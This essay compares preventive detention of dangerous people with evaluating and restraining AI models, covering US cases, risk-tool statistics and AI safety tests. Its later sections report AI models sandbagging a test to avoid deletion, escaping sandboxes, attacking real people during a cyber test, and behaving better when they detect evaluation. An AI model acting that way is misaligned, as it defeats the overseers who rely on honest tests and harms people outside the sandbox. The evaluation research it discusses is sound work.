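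The employee comparison fits the wholesaler better than the developer. The wholesaler gave the agent its task, benefited from its work and could have stopped using it at any time. The developer didn't set the task, but it made a model capable of breaking into a server, so liability by kind suits it better. Both rules could apply at once. If the wholesaler had to pay first, it would want to recover the money from the developer, but a small customer is unlikely to get a promise of reimbursement into the developer's standard contract unless the law requires it.

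## When may people be confined because they are dangerous and not because they are guilty?

A court can order a dangerous dog destroyed without deciding that the dog deserves it. Courts and health officials can also confine people who do not deserve it, if they seem dangerous enough. Lawyers call this preventive detention when it is meant to prevent future harm rather than punish past harm. The table shows the five main forms, with American rules for all except quarantine. "Clear and convincing evidence" is an American standard of proof, stricter than the balance of probabilities used in most civil cases but less strict than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

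| Form | Who can be confined | Proof required | When it should end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | People who have, or may have, a dangerous infectious disease | Varies; exposure may be enough | When they can no longer infect others |
| Civil commitment | People with a mental illness who are dangerous to themselves or others | Clear and convincing evidence of both illness and danger | When they are no longer ill or no longer dangerous |
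| Confinement after an insanity verdict | People who committed a criminal act because of mental illness | Insanity at the time, on the balance of probabilities | When they are no longer ill or no longer dangerous |
| Detention before trial | People facing serious charges | Clear and convincing evidence that no conditions of release would keep others safe | At the end of the trial |
| Detention after a sentence | In Kansas, sexual offenders with a "mental abnormality" that makes them likely to offend again | Proof beyond reasonable doubt | When the abnormality no longer makes them dangerous |

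### Five American cases

Frank Addington's mother asked a Texas court to commit him to a mental hospital after police arrested him for threatening to assault her. He accepted that he was mentally ill but denied that he was dangerous. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how sure a jury must be before it commits someone indefinitely. It rejected the balance of probabilities, because the person should not have to share the risk of a mistake equally with the state. It also rejected the criminal standard, because psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that the state might never meet it.

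*Clear but Unconvincing* argues that the Court should have chosen the criminal standard of proof. The Court's reasoning is awkward, since doubt about a diagnosis would normally be a reason to demand more proof before locking someone up. But the Court also argued that a seriously ill person without treatment is not wholly free, and that doctors and relatives would have many chances to correct a wrongful commitment. These arguments are reasonable if the hospital provides treatment and reviews its patients.

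In 1975 a man named Jones tried to steal a jacket from a department store in Washington, D.C., a crime with a maximum sentence of one year. He had paranoid schizophrenia, and the court found him not guilty by reason of insanity and sent him to a mental hospital. After more than a year there, he argued that he must be released unless the government could meet the standard in *Addington*. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him by five votes to four in *Jones v. United States* (1983). It reasoned that a prison sentence reflects society's response to a crime, whereas Jones was in hospital to recover, which could take an unpredictable amount of time. He could seek release at a hearing within 50 days and every six months after that, but he had to prove that he was no longer ill or no longer dangerous.

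The decision is logical, but a sane thief would have been better off. Blame limits what the state can do to a thief, because a small crime deserves only a small punishment. Once the state stops blaming someone, any limit has to depend on how dangerous they are, and the Court let Congress infer from a non-violent attempt to steal a jacket that a person was dangerous enough to confine.

Terry Foucha entered a couple's home in Louisiana with a revolver, probably during a drug-induced psychosis. A court acquitted him by reason of insanity, and by 1988 he had recovered. But he had been in several fights at the hospital, and a doctor said he had an antisocial personality, which was not a mental disease and could not be treated. The doctor would not "feel comfortable in certifying" that he was safe. Under Louisiana law, Foucha had to prove he was not dangerous, so he stayed in the hospital.

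In *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the state could not keep Terry Foucha in a psychiatric hospital after his insanity acquittal unless he was both mentally ill and dangerous. If an antisocial personality were enough, the majority reasoned, the state could also keep many convicts after they had served their sentences. Justice O'Connor, who cast the fifth vote, left room for narrower laws that would confine dangerous acquittees after they recovered. She also pointed out that states need not offer an insanity defence. A state without one could convict and imprison people like Foucha, even if they were morally innocent.

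Louisiana had relied on *United States v. Salerno* (1987), in which the U.S. Supreme Court allowed judges to detain sane adults before trial because of the danger they posed. Prosecutors said Anthony Salerno led the Genovese crime family and had joined two murder conspiracies. The Court held that his detention was regulation, not punishment, because Congress wanted to prevent crime and had gone no further than that required. Defendants under the law also had protections that Foucha mostly lacked. It applied only to serious charges, and the government had to prove the danger at a hearing where the defendant could have a lawyer. Judges had to give written reasons, defendants could appeal quickly, and other legislation limited how long they could wait for trial.

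Corrado (1996) objects in *Punishment and the Wild Beast of Prey* that calling detention "regulation" does not settle whether it is wrong. This is true, but the limits in *Salerno* matter more than the label. Three months in jail before a trial is a serious loss, but a much smaller one than confinement with no end date.

Leroy Hendricks had a long history of sexually abusing children and was about to leave prison when Kansas asked a court to commit him under a new law. He agreed that he had paedophilia, and testified that he could not control his desires when he got "stressed out". The U.S. Supreme Court upheld his commitment by five votes to four in *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997). A state must prove that a dangerous person has a condition that makes it hard for them to control their behaviour, but doctors do not have to consider that condition a mental illness.

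The U.S. Supreme Court later explained, in *Kansas v. Crane* (2002), that a state must prove that a person has serious difficulty controlling his behavior, but need not prove a total lack of control. Justice Scalia thought this gave juries no useful guidance. According to FindLaw's *The Supreme Court's Decision in Kansas v. Crane*, he asked whether a judge should tell jurors to commit Crane only if he could not control himself "3 times out of 10".

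The required condition may also add little to the finding of danger. Corrado notes that under laws of this kind, the only evidence of a disorder is usually a tendency to commit sexual crimes, and the only evidence of that tendency is that the person has committed or is charged with such crimes. *A population at risk* (2002) warns that *Hendricks* lets states commit a broad range of people, and focuses on those who misuse drugs or alcohol.

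### The argument from autonomy

Many philosophers and lawyers think that the state should wait for a responsible person to commit a crime. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A responsible person can choose not to commit a crime, however likely they are to commit it.
2. Confining them because of a prediction takes that choice away.
3. The state must not take that choice away from a responsible person.
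4. People who are not responsible for their dangerous behaviour do not have that choice.
5. So only people who are not responsible may be confined for danger alone.

Corrado defends premise 1 against the objection that if we can predict what someone will do, they are not free to do otherwise. In Corrado's example, a parent has sworn not to answer the phone for an hour and then hears that their child has been in an accident and that the hospital is about to call. Everyone can predict that the parent will answer, but the parent still answers freely.

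Premise 3 is harder to defend. Andrew von Hirsch, a criminal law theorist, bases it on the great value of individual freedom. But Corrado points out that locking up a few violent people might increase total freedom, since their victims would otherwise lose much of theirs. Von Hirsch's argument therefore works only if people have a right to freedom that does not depend on such totals, and its defenders must then explain why the state may still tax and conscript people. An obvious answer is that confinement takes away nearly everything at once, including a person's home, work and family life. This makes confinement much harder to justify than a tax, but does not show that it can never be justified.

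Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that the state may not confine responsible people just because they are dangerous, not that it may confine everyone else. A person in psychosis also wants to go home, and the state needs a positive reason to stop them, such as protecting other people or treating the illness.

### Desert, disease and the gap between them

In *Neither Desert nor Disease* (1999), the law professor Stephen Morse argues that American law generally recognises two grounds for confining dangerous people. The state may imprison someone who deserves punishment for a crime (desert), or confine someone whose danger comes from a condition that makes them not responsible (disease). Neither ground covers a man who has served his whole sentence for rape, is sane and says he will probably rape again.

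Legislatures are under great pressure to close this gap, and can do so by stretching the idea of what an offender deserves, as very long sentences for repeat offenders do, or the idea of disease, as the Kansas law does. Kansas punished Hendricks as someone responsible for his actions, and then, when his sentence was ending, kept him confined on the ground that he could not control them. Perhaps someone can have enough control to deserve punishment but too little to be released safely. But the state should have to prove this, and a definition as loose as "mental abnormality" makes that too easy to prove.

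Morse had earlier proposed a new crime to cover part of the gap. It would apply to people with a record of serious violence who knew they were extremely likely to do grave harm in the immediate future and did not commit themselves to an institution or take other steps to prevent it. A court could punish them for recklessly endangering others, so the state would be acting on the basis of what they deserved.

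Corrado replies that such a person has no duty to lock themselves up, because they have a much easier way to avoid doing harm: choosing not to do it. Someone who takes a sedative and then drives is different, because by then good intentions may not be enough. The reply works well for someone like Salerno, who could have stopped giving orders. It works less well for Hendricks, who expected to lose control under stress and so was more like the driver. Morse's crime therefore fits best where the person's responsibility is most in doubt.

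Corrado also rejects the common argument that predictions are too unreliable to justify any detention. How well anyone can predict violence is a separate question, but suppose we know that six out of ten people will commit murder, without knowing which six. If we release all ten to avoid wrongly detaining four, six people will be killed. The rule that it is better to free ten guilty people than to convict one innocent person is a poor guide here, because acquitting a guilty person does not usually lead to someone's death.

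A few writers would allow preventive detention only for people who have already committed a crime. Jean Floud and Warren Young argued in *Dangerousness and Criminal Justice* (1981) that everyone has a right to be presumed harmless until they commit a serious offence. Corrado thinks this only restates the conclusion, because it doesn't explain why other strong evidence of danger could not defeat the presumption. Requiring a past offence may still be a good safeguard in practice, because it stops officials from detaining anyone they happen to find frightening.

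### Quarantine

Quarantine seems to contradict the argument from autonomy, since most people in quarantine are responsible adults. Corrado distinguishes quarantine from detaining violent people by how the harm would happen. Someone with a highly infectious disease may infect others just by being near them, however careful they are, whereas a violent person harms others only by choosing to. On this view, quarantine is much harder to justify for HIV, which people can usually avoid passing on.

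The philosophers Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso think this difference matters less, because they deny that anyone has the kind of free will that would make them deserve to suffer. They would replace punishment with a system modelled on quarantine. The state could confine dangerous offenders to protect other people, but only as far as necessary, in decent conditions and with help to change. They would base this power on the right of self-defence, which can be used even against people who are not to blame.

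One of the two main objections in *Pushing the boundaries of the quarantine model* (Farina, Lavazza and Levin, 2023) is that doctors can tell almost exactly when a patient has stopped being infectious, whereas no test shows when an offender has stopped being dangerous. This overstates the contrast, because health officials often quarantine people who were exposed to a disease but never caught it. But quarantine usually lasts only days or weeks, so a mistake does much less harm than it does when an offender is detained.

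Farina and colleagues' other objection concerns people who are dangerous only once. Vitaly Kaloev lost his family in a plane crash in 2002 and killed the air traffic controller he held responsible. He had no earlier criminal record and, according to Farina and colleagues, never offended again. If the state confines people only for future danger, it seems to have no reason to confine Kaloev, and other people might expect to get away with similar revenge. Pereboom has said that fines and short prison terms could deter such crimes, but Farina and colleagues reply that this brings back the punishment that quarantine was supposed to replace. The objection is serious if quarantine covers all offenders, but much less so if it covers only people who cannot be blamed, since the state can go on punishing everyone else.

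Douglas (2019), in *Is Preventive Detention Morally Worse than Quarantine?*, finds that detaining offenders after their punishment can carry more stigma than quarantine, protect fewer people and fall more heavily on the poor, but that none of these differences always holds. HIV, for example, carries a strong stigma, and tuberculosis is especially common among homeless people and prisoners.

Douglas sees no good reason why criminal courts, but not health officials, should have to avoid making people suffer more than they deserve. If the state should avoid inflicting undeserved suffering, so should everyone who acts for it. This is somewhat uncomfortable for defenders of quarantine, who rarely discuss what the people confined deserve.

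Douglas takes most seriously the argument that detention is disrespectful because it treats a person who can reason as if they were an animal that can only be restrained. But a motorway's central barrier also restrains drivers without reasoning with them, and nobody finds it insulting. The authorities can also appeal to a detained person's reason through therapy. The insult may instead lie in predicting that a person will behave badly, but Douglas replies that tax officials make a similar prediction when they watch very rich people more closely, and that this seems acceptable.

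Douglas doubts it would help to say that predictions are disrespectful only when they lead to serious harm. But even if the harm does not make a prediction more insulting, it clearly matters to whether acting on the prediction is fair. A tax inspection takes some of an honest millionaire's time, while detention may take years of a harmless person's life. Douglas also argues only against the claim that preventive detention is always worse in some respect. It could still be worse in most cases, which matters more to people deciding whether to allow it.

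### May we harm someone who is dangerous but innocent?

Philosophers of self-defence have discussed a more extreme version of this problem. In *Self-Defense* (1991), Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines that you are lying on your deck when a villain pushes a man off the cliff above. If he lands on you, he will live and you will die. You can move your awning so that he misses you, but then he will fall to his death. Thomson thinks you may move it. She argues that even though the man is not at fault, he is about to violate your right not to be killed, so he has no right that you not kill him.

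Michael Otsuka disagrees in *Killing the Innocent in Self-Defense* (1994). He argues that the falling man has no more control over his fall than a stone would, and a falling stone cannot violate anybody's rights. Otsuka therefore thinks the man is morally like a bystander, whom you may not kill to save yourself. He says the same of an attacker who acts but is not responsible, such as someone in a sudden psychosis.

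Jeff McMahan argues in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (2005) that people lose their protection against defensive force only if they are morally responsible for the threat. A little responsibility can be enough. If a careful driver's car goes out of control and heads for a pedestrian, the driver is liable to defensive force because they chose an activity they knew could endanger others. Strict liability for blasting rests on similar reasoning. But the falling man made no such choice, and neither did most people who develop a psychosis.

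These disagreements are mainly about killing, and confinement is usually a much smaller harm. Even someone who agrees with Otsuka could accept that we may do limited harm to a bystander to save a life. The views therefore differ more about what we owe blameless people after confining them than about whether we may ever confine them.

Corrado gives an example of this difference. I owe you nothing if I destroy your gun to stop you shooting me, but I should pay for it if I break it by using it as a hammer to save my dam from a flood, because you did nothing to cause the flood. If Otsuka or McMahan is right, confining a blameless person is more like breaking the gun to save the dam, so the state owes that person compensation. Thomson's argument does not avoid this conclusion, because it does not show that someone detained on a prediction has lost any rights. The man in her example will certainly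 kill you unless you stop him, but the detained person might never have hurt anyone.

### Limits that do not depend on blame

If a person does not deserve to be confined, the state has to justify everything it does to them by the need to prevent harm. That leads to at least six limits:

- **Proof.** The state should have to prove that the person is dangerous. People find it very hard to prove that they are safe, as Foucha did.
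- **Least restriction.** If medication, supervision or a curfew would protect others well enough, the state has no reason to confine the person.
- **Regular review.** A prisoner who becomes harmless may still have to finish a deserved sentence. Someone held only for danger should go free as soon as the danger has passed, so somebody must keep checking.
- **Decent conditions.** Making people uncomfortable does not make others safer. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 2011 that people held after their sentences must live in clearly better conditions than prisoners.
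- **Treatment.** If people must change before they can leave, the state should help them change.
- **Compensation.** Corrado thinks it fair to pay people who lose their freedom for everyone else's benefit, and that the cost would discourage the state from detaining people carelessly. Germany compensates many people in quarantine for lost earnings, but detainees who are thought violent rarely get anything.

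Compensation is the most controversial limit, because few voters would want to pay someone like Hendricks. His past crimes may give the state a reason to pay him less, but that reason does not apply to someone with an illness who has never done anything wrong.

### England's indeterminate sentences

In 2005, courts in England and Wales began to pass sentences of imprisonment for public protection (IPP) on people who had committed certain violent or sexual offences and seemed likely to do serious harm in future. The judge set a tariff, the minimum time the offender had to serve as punishment. After that, the offender stayed in prison until the Parole Board decided that confinement was no longer necessary to protect the public. These prisoners were to blame for their crimes, but after the tariff only the danger they posed justified holding them.

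The government had expected imprisonment for public protection (IPP) to add about 900 prisoners. Courts passed more than 8,700 IPP sentences, and by 2012 about 6,000 people were in prison under them. One reason was that the law required little proof that an offender was dangerous. Until 2008, judges had to presume that anyone with a previous conviction for a listed offence was dangerous, unless this would be unreasonable. Judges also had little freedom to choose a milder sentence, and some passed IPPs with minimum terms (tariffs) of only a few months.

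Prisoners usually had to complete courses to persuade the Parole Board that they had become safer, but many prisons did not offer the courses. Brett James, Nicholas Wells and Jeffrey Lee had minimum terms of about two years, one year, and nine months respectively, and all three were kept in prison beyond those terms while they waited for courses. In *James, Wells and Lee v. the United Kingdom* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights held that their detention had been arbitrary during the periods when the authorities gave them no reasonable opportunity to make progress. It awarded each man a few thousand euros. The court objected to making release depend on rehabilitation without providing it, not to indeterminate sentences as such.

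Parliament abolished the sentence in 2012, but not for people already serving it. In March 2025, about 2,500 of them were in prison. About 1,000 had never been released, and well over half of those were at least ten years past their tariffs. The rest had been released and then recalled, which can happen when someone breaks the conditions of release without committing a new crime. A 2024 law made it easier for people who had been released to have these conditions lifted, but it did not give those still in prison a release date.

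In 2022 the House of Commons Justice Committee recommended that courts resentence everyone serving a sentence of imprisonment for public protection (IPP). The Conservative government and the Labour government that followed both refused, mainly because some prisoners would go free without the Parole Board finding them safe. That worry is reasonable, since some would probably commit serious crimes, but so would many prisoners with ordinary sentences, who go free when their time is up. Long confinement without a release date can also cause despair and anger, which may make a prisoner look too dangerous to release.

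## How well can danger be predicted before any harm is done?

Preventive detention is only as good as the predictions behind it, and even an accurate test gives many wrong answers when few people are dangerous. Suppose 10,000 people are being considered for release, and 1 percent of them will do serious harm. A test is right 90 percent of the time, both about the dangerous people and about the harmless ones:

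| | Will do serious harm | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test flags them | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Test clears them | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 people flagged are dangerous, about 8 percent. Detaining everyone flagged would mean locking up eleven harmless people for each dangerous one. Harmless people outnumber dangerous ones 99 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces many mistakes.

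Statisticians call the share of people who will do harm the base rate. If the base rate is *b*, the test catches a share *s* of the dangerous people and wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless ones, then the share of flagged people who are dangerous is

*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

If 20 percent of the people tested were dangerous, 69 percent of those flagged by the same test would be dangerous. If only 1 percent were dangerous, the test would have to wrongly flag fewer than one in a hundred harmless people for a flagged person to be more likely than not to be dangerous.

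The test is much better at clearing people. Of the 8,920 people it clears, only 10, or about one in 900, go on to do serious harm.

### The patients New York had to let go

It is hard to find out how many detained people are harmless, because the state rarely releases them all. New York came close to doing so in 1966, after the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Baxstrom v. Herold*. Johnnie Baxstrom had been convicted of assault, and the state kept him in a secure hospital run by its prison department after his sentence ended. The Court held that he was entitled to the same kind of hearing as anyone else facing civil commitment. New York then moved 967 patients in a similar position from its two hospitals for the "criminally insane" to ordinary mental hospitals.

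In *Careers of the Criminally Insane* (1974), the sociologists Henry Steadman and Joseph Cocozza reported that about 20 percent of the patients assaulted somebody over the next four years, in hospital or outside. Only about 3 percent behaved dangerously enough to go back to a secure hospital. Of 121 patients who had been living in the community for an average of two and a half years, nine had a new conviction, only one of them for a violent crime.

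A few years later, Pennsylvania had to move patients out of a secure hospital. Terence Thornberry and Joseph Jacoby followed 438 of them for four years and reported in *The Criminally Insane* (1979) that about 14 percent were violent.

These studies are good evidence that the hospitals had held many people without good reason, but weaker evidence that nobody can predict violence. The New York patients were in their late forties on average, and people tend to become less violent as they age. Many stayed in ordinary hospitals, where staff could still watch them, and arrest records miss some violence. It is also doubtful that anyone had made a careful prediction about each patient. Some had probably stayed locked up mainly because nobody had checked whether they still needed to be.

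### How accurate are risk tools?

Two psychiatrists who had not examined Thomas Barefoot told a Texas jury that he would be violent in future, and the jury sentenced him to death. In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the American Psychiatric Association told the U.S. Supreme Court that such long-term predictions were wrong about two times out of three. The Court allowed the evidence anyway, observing that the association did not think psychiatrists were "always wrong with respect to future dangerousness, only most of the time".

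Many clinicians now use structured tools instead of relying on judgement alone. *Ethical and legal considerations of artificial intelligence applications* explains that these tools usually combine facts about a person's past, such as age at first offence, with things that can change, such as current symptoms or drug use.

In a 2012 meta-analysis in the *BMJ*, Seena Fazel and colleagues pooled 73 samples, with 24,827 people from 13 countries, to test how well such tools work. About 24 percent of the people offended again, over an average of just over four years. The tools for predicting violence flagged 92 percent of the people who became violent, but also 64 percent of those who did not. In a typical sample, 41 percent of the people flagged went on to be violent, while 91 percent of those rated low-risk did not. Of the people flagged by tools for predicting sexual offending, only 23 percent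 went on to commit a sexual offence.

The 41 percent figure is much higher than the 8 percent in the example above because the base rate was high. With the same error rates in a population where only 1 percent were dangerous, roughly one flagged person in 70 would be dangerous. Fazel and colleagues counted people rated as a moderate risk as flagged, which increases the number of false alarms. A stricter cut-off would produce fewer false alarms but miss more dangerous people. The researchers concluded that the evidence did not support using these tools alone to decide on detention or release.

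Later research has not changed this conclusion much. In *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (2023), Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, including Fazel, reviewed studies of people discharged from secure psychiatric hospitals. They searched four databases for work published up to November 2022 and graded each study's risk of bias. They found mixed evidence on whether the tools work, and suggested that hospitals reconsider which ones they use.

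More information may not help much either. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use. It correctly predicted whether defendants in a Florida county would be arrested again within two years about 65 percent of the time. People recruited online, who read a short description of each defendant, did about as well, as did a formula that used only the defendant's age and number of previous convictions. A better tool may be developed, but much of what makes someone violent on a particular day may not be knowable two years earlier.

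### Why the mistakes lean towards confinement

A person detained as dangerous cannot prove the prediction wrong. If a hospital holds 100 patients and 80 of them would have been harmless, nobody finds out which 80. Their quiet behaviour may even look like proof that detention is working. But if a hospital releases someone who then kills a stranger, everybody hears about it. Officials therefore often learn when they have released a dangerous person but almost never when they have detained a harmless one, so even a conscientious official is likely to become too cautious over time.

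Officials also have selfish reasons for caution. Let *p* be the chance that someone will do serious harm if released, *H* the cost of that harm, and *C* the cost of confining a person who would have been harmless. Confinement does more good than harm, on this simple view, only if *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means that

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

If the harm is four times as bad as the wrongful confinement, the state should confine someone only when the chance of harm is above 20 percent. But the official who decides suffers neither the harm nor the confinement. Releasing someone who then hurts people could end the official's career, while detaining someone unnecessarily will probably have no consequences for them. For the official, *C* is therefore close to zero, and it makes sense to detain even people who are very unlikely to hurt anyone. The doctor who would not certify that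 Terry Foucha was safe was in roughly this position.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

An evaluation of an AI model is also a prediction of danger, and it can measure two different things. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when it tries. For example, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 on tasks relevant to AI research before its release. It judged the model substantially more capable than an earlier one, Fable 5.1, on tasks whose answers can be checked, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. A tendency evaluation measures what a model does when it has a chance to misbehave. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, calls this "a significantly harder scientific problem".

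Under the two routes to liability for animals, an animal counts as dangerous either because of what it can do, as with tigers, or only because of what it tends to do, as with most dogs.

A model that breaks into a well-defended system during a test has shown that it can. Failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may have given the model poor tools or instructions, or the model may have held back. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that worked out all the correct answers to a test and then deliberately failed it to avoid being deleted, although nobody had told it to preserve itself.

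To test whether a model tends to misbehave, researchers have to build a situation in which it could and see whether it does. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models act as research assistants inside a simulated AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research. UK AISI reports using 297 scenarios, which varied the research's purpose, its methods, and whether it threatened the tested model's continued operation. Other AI models graded the results, and people reviewed them. The institute warns that the tests cover only a limited range of bad behaviour.

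### What is easier than with people

Testers can put the same AI model in the same situation many times, which a parole board cannot do with a prisoner. The AI Security Institute ran 43 tests of Mythos 5 on the cyber-security challenge that led it to invent fake identities. In nine of them, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21 percent, though with so few runs the true rate in that situation could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 35 percent. This is still a much more direct measurement than anyone can make of a human being. Someone using a risk tool can learn only that 41 percent of people with a similar score became violent, not whether a particular person will.

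Repetition also lets testers measure fairly rare behaviour. If a model never misbehaves in *n* independent trials, its true rate of misbehaviour is probably below 3/*n* (with 95 percent confidence). One clean run through each of 297 scenarios would therefore suggest a rate below about 1 percent, at least in situations like those. To show that a model breaks into something less than once in 100,000 tasks, testers would need about 300,000 clean trials. Running that many trials on a model would be expensive but possible, whereas a patient's risk cannot be measured by releasing the patient over and over.

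Testers can also rerun an incident involving an AI and change one detail at a time, which nobody can do with a human crime. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the cyber-security test as a simulation to find out why Mythos 5 had attacked real people. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but gave bad arguments for believing this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies did similar things, though less often.

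Finally, researchers can read some of what a model's internal states represent, and sometimes change those states. These methods are still imperfect, and outsiders often cannot use them. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that external evaluators need access to these internal states because a model may realise that it is being tested but not write this down.

### What is harder than with people

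A test can only cover situations that somebody thought of. Between January and July 2026, Anthropic's models got into real companies' systems in four cases during cyber-security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but they had been connected to the open internet by mistake. Probably nobody had planned to measure what a model does when its instructions describe real systems as fake. People also behave in unexpected ways, but next year's patients will be much like this year's.

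AI models also change much faster than people do. In November 2026 Anthropic reported fewer escapes by Mythos 5.2 from a sandbox in controlled tests, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*. Help Net Security gives the figures in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The company had deliberately weakened the sandbox and counted how often each model used passwords or files from outside it:

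| Model | Scenarios in which it went outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39 percent |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3 percent |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1 percent |

Mythos 5.2 behaved so much better than Mythos 5 that predictions based on the earlier model's results would have been badly wrong. Such improvement is not guaranteed. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, the version in between, was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. Testers can therefore use an evaluation to predict the behavior of only the version they tested, and they have to start again whenever the developer retrains the model.

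### When the model suspects a test

The most worrying difference is that a model may behave well because it detects that it is being tested, and it only has to keep this up for the length of the test. Prisoners are also often on their best behaviour before a parole hearing, but they have to keep it up for months in front of guards and cellmates.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening. In one of the institute's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs, according to a Chinese report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The model may have been wary without believing it was being tested, but almost none of the runs show what it does when the possibility has not occurred to it.

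Earlier models suspected tests less often, or at least wrote about it less. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, put the rate at 1 to 2 percent for Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 and about 21 percent for some experimental models. But what a model writes is a poor guide to whether it suspects a test. IAPS reports that the British institute found Opus 4.6 could correctly identify tests 80 percent of the time but disclosed that it knew in only 2.3 percent of interactions.

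In Anthropic's automated audits, an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states looked for signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. It found them in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and complains that the company says very little about how the model's behaviour changed as a result. The complaint is fair, because a model that suspects a test might behave better, worse or just differently, and only better behaviour would make it look safer than it is.

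There is some evidence that models behave better when they think they are being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two models a task with a tempting way to cheat, with and without a line saying it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs without the line and 7 percent with it. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the result is relevant to both. The experiment took only a couple of days and used one task, chosen because an earlier experiment had suggested it would be revealing, and peralice calls the work very tentative. But Hobbhahn had also reported that models did more covert harm when researchers reduced the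 models' awareness of being tested, and less when researchers increased it.

A model that recognises tests can seem much less dangerous than it is. Suppose a model leaves its sandbox in 30 percent of situations it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90 percent of tests, testers will see it leave in 3 percent of them. A model that leaves 3 percent of the time, whatever it believes, would get the same score. Nothing shows that Mythos 5.2 is the first kind of model, but its score of 3.1 percent does not rule this out. Anthropic says that the model's suspicion that it is being tested makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer models did better than Mythos 5 because of improved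 training or because they were aware of being tested.

A model can also become more dangerous when it suspects that its situation isn't real. Mythos 5 attacked real people partly because it had convinced itself they were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model wrote that it thought nothing was real. That seems right, since a model that can make this mistake about what is real in a test can also make it elsewhere.

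One partial remedy is to monitor models in ordinary use, where they have less reason to suspect a test. Anthropic reported that some kinds of unwanted behaviour by Mythos 5.1 occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of the completions it monitored, and that this behaviour was aimed at finishing the user's task. This is reassuring about typical behaviour, but even a tiny rate can produce many cases over millions of completions, and monitoring finds harm only once the model is already in use.

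### Which mistakes carry over to AI

The base-rate problem also applies to searches for rare misbehaviour by AI. After its cyber-security incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and a second scan, by Claude, found only the four incidents the company already knew about. It would be indefensible to lock people up on the basis of a scan that was wrong more than two million times for each real case, but this was a sensible way to decide which transcripts to examine, because each false alarm took only a little computing.

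Mistaken restraint is easier to detect with AI than with people. A hospital that keeps a harmless patient never learns that it was wrong, but a developer that holds back a harmless model can keep testing it and let outsiders test it. Officials' bias towards confinement carries over to AI only in part. A regulator who approves a model that then shuts down a power grid will be in the same position as a doctor who released a killer. A developer is under nearly the opposite pressure, because it earns nothing from a model it does not release and may lose customers to a less careful rival. Whether too many models are held back or too many are released will probably depend on who has the power to stop a release.

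People and products differ most in *C*, the loss from restraining something harmless. A detained person loses years of life that nobody can give back, whereas holding back a product mostly means lost money and delay. Suppose that holding back a model for three months would cost its developer and customers $50 million, and that the harm it might do would cost $10 billion. By the formula, waiting is then the better choice if the chance of harm is above about 0.5 percent. An 8 percent chance would be more than enough to justify the delay, though it is far too low to justify locking up 1,080 people. The figures would be different for a model that hospitals already relied on, because withdrawing it could lead to deaths. And if some AI systems are moral patients, restraining them may also harm them in ways that nobody knows how to measure. But for an ordinary delay before release, the base-rate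 objection is much weaker than it is for detaining people.

Missed dangers are the more serious problem for AI. The tools for predicting human violence were fairly reliable when they rated someone low-risk and least reliable when they flagged someone as dangerous. The reverse may well be true for AI models. Testers have solid evidence about a model if it breaks into a stranger's computer during a test, but they learn much less if it does nothing wrong in a thousand tests, because it may have detected that it was being tested.

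## When may an AI system be stopped before it does harm?

The main argument against detaining sane adults for what they might do is that they can still choose not to do it. This argument does not protect an AI system that is not a moral agent. Like a tiger caged before it has bitten anyone, such a system loses no moral choice when it is stopped, because it cannot weigh the moral reasons against causing harm.

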